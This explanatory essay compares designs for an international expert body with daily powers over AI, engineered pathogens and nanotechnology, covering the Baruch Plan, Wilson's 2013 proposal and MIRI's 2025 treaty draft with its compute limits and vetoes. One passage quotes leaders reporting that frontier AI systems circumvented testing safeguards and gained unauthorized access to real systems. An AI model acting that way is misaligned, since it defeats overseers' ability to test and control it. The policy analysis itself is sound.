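# Designing an international treaty body of experts with day-to-day authority over catastrophic technological risks

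## What a treaty body of experts is and why states might give it daily powers

A treaty body of experts is a standing group of specialists that states set up by treaty to carry out tasks under it. Members are chosen for their technical competence and make decisions as individuals, not as government delegates. Such groups already work on human rights, narcotic drugs and the outer limits of the continental shelf. The lawyer Grant Wilson proposed such a body for emerging technologies in 2013, and a few lawyers and AI researchers have since explored whether one could make binding daily decisions about technologies that might kill millions of people. States would keep control of the treaty. The experts would issue permits, order inspections and adjust technical thresholds, and in an emergency they could order work to stop.

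### The legal vocabulary

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, states phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A state becomes a party to a treaty when it accepts the text as binding, usually in two steps. First its representative signs, which signals support but does not yet create the main obligations. Then the state ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it, often after a vote in parliament. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so it did not become a party and the protocol's emission limits did not apply to it.

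All the parties to a treaty together form the conference of the parties, which holds the highest authority under the treaty. The yearly climate summits, known as "COPs", are meetings of this kind. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat handles administration. The climate secretariat in Bonn collects national reports and prepares the summits, but it has no vote at them. Technical detail usually goes into an annex at the back of the treaty, which the parties can often change by a quicker procedure than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists the chemicals its inspectors monitor.

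A treaty body is any organ that a treaty creates to do work under it. The best known is probably the Human Rights Committee, whose eighteen independent experts examine how well the parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights comply with it.

### Advising and deciding

The Human Rights Committee can find that a government has violated the covenant, but most governments do not regard its findings as legally binding, so it is in effect an advisory body. The Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism, by contrast, decided which emission-cutting projects in developing countries earned tradable carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol. Its ten members sat in a personal capacity. The parties wrote the board's rules and could rewrite them at their yearly meeting, but they did not vote on individual projects. Decisions that a body makes under rules the parties have already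 agreed on are operational decisions.

Most thinking about international bodies for AI began with advisory bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. One is scientific consensus-building, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose motto is "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A body of experts with daily powers belongs under two other models, one for enforcing standards or restrictions and one for emergency response.

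Whether a panel's finding is advice or a decision depends on its legal effect, not its subject matter. Suppose a panel finds that a new AI model can help a novice make a pathogen. This finding is advice if the panel only reports it, but it becomes an operational decision if the treaty obliges every party to suspend the model in response. A drafter can therefore turn an advisory panel into a regulator by adding one clause, even unintentionally.

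States can give up control by delegating or pooling it. When they delegate, they let another body decide on their behalf, as the Kyoto parties did with the carbon credit board. When they pool, they still decide themselves, but by a vote that a single state can lose. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the phase-out schedule, even for states that voted against the change. A treaty can combine the two, for example by letting experts make daily decisions that the parties can cancel by vote.

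### Why states might hand over daily decisions

The plainest reason to give experts daily powers is speed. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Because the limits amended the treaty text, three quarters of the parties had to accept them before they could take effect. They came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. Changing an annex is faster but can still take years. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its annex on chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That pace may be adequate for nerve agents, which chemists develop slowly, but it does not suit AI. Companies are deploying AI "faster than anyone — including the people building it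 — can keep up", UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

States might also give experts these powers because rivals don't trust each other to enforce the rules. A government that has promised to restrain its own AI companies has a motive to go easy on them when a foreign competitor pulls ahead, and the other parties know it. If experts whom no single government controls judge who has crossed a threshold, each party has somewhat better reason to expect that the rule will apply to the others too. This works only if the experts are independent and can see the evidence.

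Many governments also lack the staff to judge these matters alone. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Guterres said that November that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). A common body would give them access to expertise they could not afford separately.

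The same fact also supports the case against. AllAfrica also reported that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at a UN summit the same month that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that apply to them. A dozen or so experts cannot include a national of every party, and a state with no vote on a stop order may feel that it has exchanged one distant authority for another. Expertise also cannot settle everything such a body would have to decide. Virologists can estimate how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory, but how much of that risk to accept for the sake of a vaccine is a political question, on which their opinion has no special standing.

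### Three technologies at different stages

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, put the threshold roughly between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Human extinction is the extreme case. Wilson put three technologies in this class, and at the end of 2026 they are at very different stages.

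AI is the most advanced of the three. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", whether by itself or in the hands of people who mean to do damage, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'* by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. The usual concerns are that a system escapes human control, or that a person uses one as a weapon or to build a weapon. There are early signs of the first. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by a group of leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, said that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.) No such incident has yet come near a global catastrophe, and people in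 the industry disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the UN in September that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

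Engineered organisms are dangerous because they can multiply and spread by themselves, so a small release can reach the whole world. The influenza of 1918, a natural virus, killed some fifty million people by common estimates. Biologists have had many of the relevant techniques for years. American researchers rebuilt the 1918 virus in 2005, and a Canadian team later assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen. It is unclear how many people could do so, and AI could affect that number. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul that "severe risks could be posed" by AI able to help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also lists engineered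 pandemics first among the dangers that AI could make worse.

Advanced nanotechnology here means machines that would build objects atom by atom, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in a 1986 book. The term excludes the fine particles in sunscreen and the small features on a computer chip. The technology remains hypothetical, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a general-purpose machine. Drexler's book raised the fear of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, but later writers, including Drexler, worried more about cheap and rapid production of weapons. A treaty that covered the technology now would be easier to agree on because no industry stands to lose, but harder to write because no one knows what an inspector should look for.

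### What exists and what leaders have asked for

No international body holds daily regulatory powers over catastrophic risk from any of the three. The General Assembly created the UN panel on AI by resolution in August 2025, and its task is to inform (Kashmir Life, *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*). In July 2026 the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were falling behind the technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). In November it advised countries that they could use existing AI systems, adapt open ones or build their own, and should choose according to national priorities (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). The panel can publish such findings as often as it likes, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

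The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright, but its only permanent staff is a small Implementation Support Unit, and no inspectorate checks whether parties comply. Nanotechnology has no treaty of its own.

Political demand for something stronger has grown fast, almost entirely over AI. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The September call for control of frontier models came out on the 21st. Its 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The list stayed open, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government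 publishes frontier AI control call*.

The signatories asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", which falls short of asking them to create one. The institution would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would alert governments but leave the decisions to them, so the institution would lack the daily powers of a body with authority over permits or stop orders. The power to set standards could amount to more, but only if the standards were binding, and the signatories did not specify whether they would be.

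Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on the list. All of them except China had joined the 2024 Seoul statement on AI and weapons. Governments seem to find it much easier to agree that a danger exists than to endorse an institution to deal with it, although Britain and France were pursuing their own plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20, and President Emmanuel Macron has gathered signatures for a separate Paris Call.

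Guterres went further two months later. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune. The UN's news service, in a report reprinted by allAfrica, led with a milder version, in which states would "begin discussions" on a framework. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres repeated the request for independent oversight to the Security Council the next day, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

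There are good reasons to doubt the timetable. In the same Express Tribune report, the news agency AFP described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. American technology executives had agreed in September only to a voluntary code. *International AI Institutions* adds a longer-running obstacle: states now tend to extend existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and the United States has come to prefer non-binding agreements to treaties.

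Still, a request for "independent and credible oversight" leaves nearly every design choice to the treaty's drafters. They would have to choose which decisions go to the experts and which stay with governments, and whether one body should cover AI, biology and nanotechnology or each should have its own. The treaty would need to set out the conditions under which the body may act, how its members get and keep their seats, and what inspectors and money it has. It would also need a rule, compatible with national constitutions, for how states can overturn a decision, and a way for the people affected to hold the experts to account. Which of these choices would let a body act in time, and which would persuade a state to ratify?

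## Three designs on paper: 1946, 2013 and 2025

American officials faced most of these choices in 1946, when the dangerous technology was atomic energy. Grant Wilson considered them for emerging technologies in 2013. In 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote a draft agreement of fifteen articles. No state has adopted any of the three designs, and some are much more detailed than others. The American plan was a report and a speech, Wilson's is one part of a law paper, and only MIRI's is written as treaty clauses that a negotiator could edit.

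### An authority that runs the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to limit atomic energy to peaceful purposes. The US State Department needed a plan to bring to the commission, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, led the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After about seven weeks, they recommended an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

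The consultants proposed to give the dangerous work to the Authority itself rather than rely on inspectors to enforce a ban on atomic weapons. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee thought that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at the intentions of people whose daily work was legal. Under the proposal, anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. National and private laboratories would keep the work that did not threaten international security.

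The Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial production and finally explosives. The letter left open how long the United States would go on making bombs. Acheson's committee worried about giving away secrets during the transition, and estimated that even the information needed for the negotiations could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

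President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the UN commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design. The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security", license and inspect the rest, and control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch believed that only the best-informed agency could tell which work was dangerous. He expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to shift with new discoveries, so he wanted the treaty to allow constant review of that line, which a drafter today would call a power to change thresholds.

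Baruch wanted the Authority to have staff of "proven competence" from many countries. He left it to a charter, still to be negotiated, to settle who would govern the Authority, how its governors would vote and whether a state could overturn their decisions.

Baruch was much more definite about punishment. States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing an Authority plant, deliberately interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, however, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but he left the veto alone in every other field. He argued that penalties had to come quickly because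 "the bomb does not wait upon debate". A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a counterproposal. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and provide for the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had. Baruch's plan would have set up international control before disposing of the bombs, and Gromyko's would have reversed that order, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk.

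Some delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. On 30 December 1946 the commission nevertheless adopted a report that included the clause, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune's story of that day, which appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reports that Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto and called the plan a violation of the UN Charter. The matter then went to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports.

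The Soviet side may not have wanted any plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Stalin already had a crash programme under way, which produced a working bomb in August 1949. A government in that position would probably have turned down any authority that owned its mines and inspected its factories, whatever the plan said about the veto.

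### A regulator for three technologies

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed one treaty for AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology, with room to add other technologies. Wilson, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote it when AI was a minor worry and engineered viruses were in the news. The treaty would create a body of experts with "general regulatory authority" over dangerous technologies in every member state. The model is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces detailed rules under laws passed by Congress. The treaty would play the role of those laws, and the experts would write the rules.

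The experts could require permits, restrict the design of a product, order an industry to report on its work, or demand a study of an activity's effects on health, society and the environment. They could also ban a technology outright. They could act on reasonable grounds for concern, without proof of danger. Violators would be liable even if they had harmed nobody.

Some of the rules would closely regulate laboratories. Facilities above a certain level of danger would have to register internationally, announce some of their experiments and open their records to international inspectors. Machines that print DNA might carry electronic locators and software that blocks dangerous sequences, an idea Wilson took from the biologist George Church. The experts would decide once or twice a year which sequences count as dangerous. A subsidiary panel could make scientists remove sensitive details from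 a paper before publication. The experts would also define professional misconduct for researchers, and national organisations similar to bar associations would apply the definition and punish offenders.

This covers far more than Baruch's plan did, but the experts would own nothing. Companies and universities would keep running their laboratories, and the experts would regulate them from outside, which is close to the arrangement that Acheson's committee had dismissed. The committee's objection still applies in biology, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same equipment. But nobody could plausibly put the world's biology laboratories under a single international owner.

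Wilson wanted the body to include scientists, lawyers, government authorities, civil-society representatives and other experts, with a fair geographical spread. Every member would need special qualifications in at least one of the technologies, and the government members would also have to understand various national legal systems. The civil-society members would tell their colleagues how much risk the public is willing to accept.

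Not all members of this body would be experts deciding only in their own name. Wilson did not specify whether the government members would take instructions from their capitals, and the civil-society members would have a duty to "strongly advocate" views gathered at public events. A mixed body might look more legitimate than a panel of scientists, but it would be harder to tell whether its decisions rest on evidence or on a bargain between the members.

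Wilson's voting rules give the experts a strong position. They would manage risks "on a day-to-day basis", while changes to the treaty would need the states' approval. To bring a new technology under the treaty, the experts could draft a resolution, which would bind every party once a majority or two thirds of all parties voted for it. Wilson adapted this procedure from the Montreal Protocol. States would also need a majority or two thirds to override an expert decision.

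Suppose the treaty has 150 parties and requires the votes of two thirds of them in both cases. The experts then need 100 votes to extend the treaty, and their opponents need 100 to cancel a ban. If 51 parties vote no, abstain or are absent, nothing changes. This protects states from new obligations when the vote is on the treaty text, but it protects the experts when the vote is on an override. Even under a simple majority, their opponents would need 76 votes.

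Wilson did not choose between a simple majority and two thirds, and left open some practical questions that could matter just as much. Wilson set no deadline for an override and did not specify whether the decision would apply in the meantime. If the parties met only once a year, a ban might run for months before they could vote on it, unless an appeal suspended it. Wilson also did not settle how the experts would vote among themselves, how long they would serve or who could dismiss them. The comparison with the EPA is weakest here, because an American president can fire the agency's head and Congress can cut its powers with an ordinary law.

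Courts would provide another check. Wilson had studied the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Judges in many American federal courts ask whether expert evidence is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. Evidence about a very unlikely catastrophe tends to meet neither standard, because nobody can test the prediction and most scientists do not expect the disaster.

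Wilson therefore suggested that states set up "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, testable or not. Alternatively, the treaty could create an international court open to citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights. That court could take over enforcement from the experts and issue penalties and injunctions. Developers would have to show that activities selected by the experts posed no unacceptable risk. Wilson designed these courts mainly for people who think a technology is too dangerous. It is less clear whether a company could use them to fight a ban.

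The public would also have a forum, perhaps a conference or a series of town-hall meetings, to discuss which technologies they want at all. A separate office would organise the events and report the results to the experts and the states. The experts would be legally required to consider public views, though not to follow them, and would have to invite comments before any major decision that was not urgent. Civil-society groups could attend the conference of the parties as observers. Wilson cited the treaty on trade in endangered species, which admits qualified groups unless a third of the parties object.

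### A technical body under two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have a narrower aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

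Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves surprise inspections and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body. The council needs consensus to act on its own initiative, but a single member can veto a decision of the technical body. Other states can join the agreement but don't get a vote. The council may invite some of them to its discussions and could admit new members later.

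The Director-General serves for four years and can serve a second term. The council can recall the Director-General only by consensus, so China could not remove one whom the United States wanted to keep. But China could probably block a second term, which would give a Director-General who wanted one a reason to avoid displeasing China in the fourth year.

The technical body has seven divisions, whose work includes tracking chips, checking how owners use them and testing models. Experts do most of this work, but every party sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. The technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. It could therefore never know more than they do, whereas Baruch wanted his Authority to know more than any government.

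Article IV limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. Developers can train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. They need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the agreement bans training above 10²⁴. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the ban on further training begins at 10²³.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the amount at which the ban begins. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone with access to the computers can count operations. They set the limits low because they do not know how many operations it takes to train a dangerous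 model.

For a run that needs approval, the developer's government must first send the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist. A new method is illegal until the technical body adds it to that list.

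Two national inspectors, not the experts, therefore hold the most important permit power. The technical body's main powers apply once a run has started. It can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, for as long as it thinks necessary. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that the Director-General considers safe.

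FLOP limits would be hard to enforce without knowing where the computers are, so Article V gives each party 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and place them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move except in emergencies. The body could also tell a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places.

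The number sixteen comes from a calculation of training time. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second if they run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate they reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore quickly train a model that should have had approval, but would need about two years to train a banned one.

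These limits would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years achieve what had taken nine times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research to slow this down, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress anyway. Somebody would then have to lower the limits, possibly in a hurry.

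Article III gives the Director-General an emergency power to immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of permitted clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, which requires both members to agree.

Emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the text does not make clear which rule prevails if Washington objects on the second day. The rule for ordinary changes is odder. Under Article XIV the technical body may change definitions and methods subject to a veto, so if neither government acts, an ordinary change apparently stands, while an emergency change lapses after thirty days. Article III makes this less certain, because there the technical body only "proposes" ordinary changes. A Director-General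 might therefore use the ordinary procedure for anything that could wait a few days.

The veto also covers pause orders. If the technical body paused a run at an American company, the United States could cancel the order by itself. China could complain to the council, but the council would apparently need American agreement to find a violation. Baruch had wanted to rule out this situation.

Scher and colleagues deal with a veto outside the council. Article XII lets any party act against a project that aims at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions. As a last resort it may use sabotage or military strikes, which the council reviews afterwards. The main limit on an American veto would therefore be what China might do in response, and the same would apply to a Chinese veto. Two nuclear powers may behave this way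 under any treaty, but it is frightening for a treaty to depend on it.

The other parties have little say in these decisions. They can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments to the main text take effect as soon as the council reaches consensus. A state can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

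### How the 2025 draft changed

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conference where every party has a vote. Below it is a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. The Director-General has the same emergency power, but a majority of the council members present and voting can confirm a change. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. No state has a veto.

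The earlier version was also easier on developers. If the agency did not answer a request for a training run within thirty days, the run could go ahead, unless the agency had asked for more time. The later version requires two inspectors to sign, so a run cannot go ahead just because the agency has not replied.

MIRI's researchers gave up the larger council partly because a treaty can be changed faster when fewer states have to agree. They also thought the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and that two rivals with little trust in each other would want to do much of the checking themselves. The notes to the earlier version had already conceded that world leaders "may be hesitant to delegate so much power to technical experts". These arguments are reasonable, but they are mostly about getting Washington and Beijing to sign, and they do not show that a technical body works better under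 two vetoes than under a majority.

The November 2025 text still appears to be current. MIRI described the same council, thresholds and veto in May 2026. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title, which keeps the thresholds and the council and refers readers to the 2025 paper for the articles themselves.

### Cancelling an expert decision

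| | *The Baruch Plan* | Wilson | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Atomic energy | AI, bioengineering, nanotechnology and later additions | AI training, chips and research |
| Who decides from day to day | The Authority's managers | Scientists, lawyers, officials, civil society and other experts | Director-General and staff; US and Chinese inspectors approve training runs |
| Main powers | Own or run dangerous plants, license and inspect the rest | Permits, bans, reporting, laboratory rules, liability | Pause orders, whitelist, exceptions, control of chip transfers |
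| Urgent decisions | No special rule | No public comment needed | Immediate change of limits for thirty days |
| Votes needed to cancel an expert decision | Left to the charter | Majority or two thirds of the parties | One council member |
| Votes needed to change the treaty | Left to the charter | Majority or two thirds of the parties | All council members |
| Punishment | Penalties fixed in advance, no veto | Fines and liability, perhaps court orders | Council by consensus; parties may also act alone |
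| Role of the public | None | Forum, comment periods, courts | Protected channels for whistleblowers |

Under Wilson's treaty, an expert decision stands unless many states act against it, while under the 2025 draft an objection from one council member is enough to block it. If the experts ordered a project in the United States to stop, the US government could block the order alone under the 2025 draft. Under Wilson's rule, with 150 parties and a simple majority, it would need the support of 75 other governments.

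The two treaties also differ in what happens when the experts' decision is blocked. Under Wilson's treaty, most work is legal until the experts restrict it, so an override makes the work legal again. The 2025 draft bans large training runs from the start, so a veto can also stop the experts from relaxing the rules. If the technical body tried to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, either government could block the change. The single veto is therefore less dangerous than it first looks. It does the most harm in cases that the original text cannot settle in advance: when better methods make the old limits too high, or when a run that both inspectors approved begins to go wrong.

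## Deciding which decisions to hand over

Every rule in a treaty needs a procedure for changing it, and a drafter can choose from four. States change the treaty text by amendment, which normally binds only the states that ratify it. They change an annex by a vote or by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The body of experts can make operational decisions, such as permits and inspections, without asking the states. It can also issue emergency orders, which bind immediately but lapse unless the states confirm them.

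An amendment can take years, while an emergency order can take a few hours, but governments have far more control over the amendment. So it makes sense to put each decision in the slowest of these four tiers that can still act in time.

Under the Montreal Protocol, roughly speaking, each government decides for itself whether to stop using a chemical and accepts that the others may help decide how quickly. To control a new group of chemicals, the parties have to amend the protocol, and each state can decline to ratify the amendment. Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can vote to speed up its phase-out. Guzman and Landsidle (2008) point out in *The Myth of International Delegation* that the faster schedule applies only to states that have already agreed to give up the chemical.

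### Sorting a decision into a tier

A drafter can start by asking how much a decision depends on values. If two experts could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do, because they care about different things, the decision belongs in the treaty text. Examples are whether anyone should ever build superintelligence and how much risk to accept for the sake of a vaccine.

Many decisions involve both values and facts, and the treaty's drafters can often separate the two. For example, governments could decide that a laboratory working on dangerous viruses must keep the risk of an escape below one in a million per year. The experts could then judge whether a particular laboratory meets that standard. If the treaty only required the experts to keep laboratories "safe", they would have to choose the acceptable risk themselves, even if the drafters hadn't intended that.

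How technical a decision is also matters, which is different from how detailed it is. The notice period before an inspection is a detail, but a diplomat can understand it as well as a biologist, so the parties can keep it in an annex. Working out whether a change to a virus makes it more contagious takes laboratory experience that many governments do not have.

Finally, the drafter should compare how long a decision stays right with how long the procedure takes. An annex that takes a year to change can hold numbers that stay correct for several years, but not ones that go out of date in months. If even an ordinary permit procedure would be too slow, and the harm would be hard to undo, the experts need the power to issue emergency orders.

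Here is how some of the decisions in Wilson's proposal and the 2025 draft might come out. Neither design follows this scheme exactly.

| Decision | Turns on values | Technical | Stays right for | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to ban superintelligence | Heavily | Partly | Years or decades | Treaty text |
| Who appoints the experts; how a state can leave | Heavily | Little | Decades | Treaty text |
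| The range within which experts may set a FLOP limit | Partly | Heavily | A year or two | Annex |
| The FLOP limit within that range | Little | Heavily | Months | Operational decision |
| Which DNA sequences a company must refuse to make | Little | Heavily | Months | Operational decision |
| A permit for one training run or experiment | Little | Heavily | Weeks | Operational decision |
| Stopping a run whose model is breaking into other systems | Little, if the treaty has settled the standard | Heavily | Hours | Emergency order |

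A treaty on advanced nanotechnology would require almost no operational decisions today, so its drafters could write the main text and leave most of the annex blank.

The hardest decisions are urgent and depend on value judgments. Suppose a laboratory is making a vaccine against a spreading epidemic, and the experts discover that its containment is failing. People may die if the work stops, and others may die if it continues. Governments should weigh those deaths against each other, but they cannot meet in time. The best the drafters can do is give the experts guidance in advance and make any order they issue expire soon, so that governments then have to decide for themselves.

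### How fast a compute limit loosens

The FLOP limits in the 2025 draft go out of date faster than any other number in these designs, though estimates of the speed vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. It estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than most earlier figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold.

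If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed limit allows what would have taken gᵗ times as much computation at the start. With g = 6, the limit loosens by about 16% in 30 days. The Kigali Amendment, which brought a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners under the Montreal Protocol, took about 2.2 years to go from adoption in October 2016 to entry into force in January 2019. That is quick for an amendment, but with g = 6 a FLOP limit would have loosened about fiftyfold in that time.

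| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loosening after 30 days | After one year | After 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6% | 2 times | About 5 times |
| Threefold | 9% | 3 times | About 11 times |
| Sixfold | 16% | 6 times | About 50 times |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could comply with a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and, after 2.2 years, train a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the ban began. Only some of the largest models of 2025 took that much. To keep blocking the models that the ban originally blocked, somebody would have to lower the limit to about 2 × 10²² FLOP by then.

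The limit on undeclared chips would have to change too, because sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but would reach 2 × 10²² in two weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes more generally that inspectors must monitor more and more computing power to detect AI systems of a given ability, unless they monitor a great deal from the beginning.

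These figures are a strong reason not to put the limit in the treaty text, but a weak reason to change it by emergency order. Nobody knows within a factor of ten how much computation a dangerous model takes, so another 16% hardly matters. The drift is also fairly predictable. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to halve about every four and a half months, so an annex could lower it on a fixed schedule and let the experts adjust the pace within a range. An emergency order would be useful after a surprise, such as a published method that made training ten times more efficient. Such a method would loosen the limit overnight by as much as it normally loosens in fifteen months.

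If the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose cut the yearly gain from better algorithms from sixfold to twofold, a limit would loosen less than fivefold in 2.2 years. The restrictions may not work that well, because a new training method is much easier to hide than a data centre. The loosening could also speed up, because better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and programming, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts AI will automate relatively early.

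### Principals and agents

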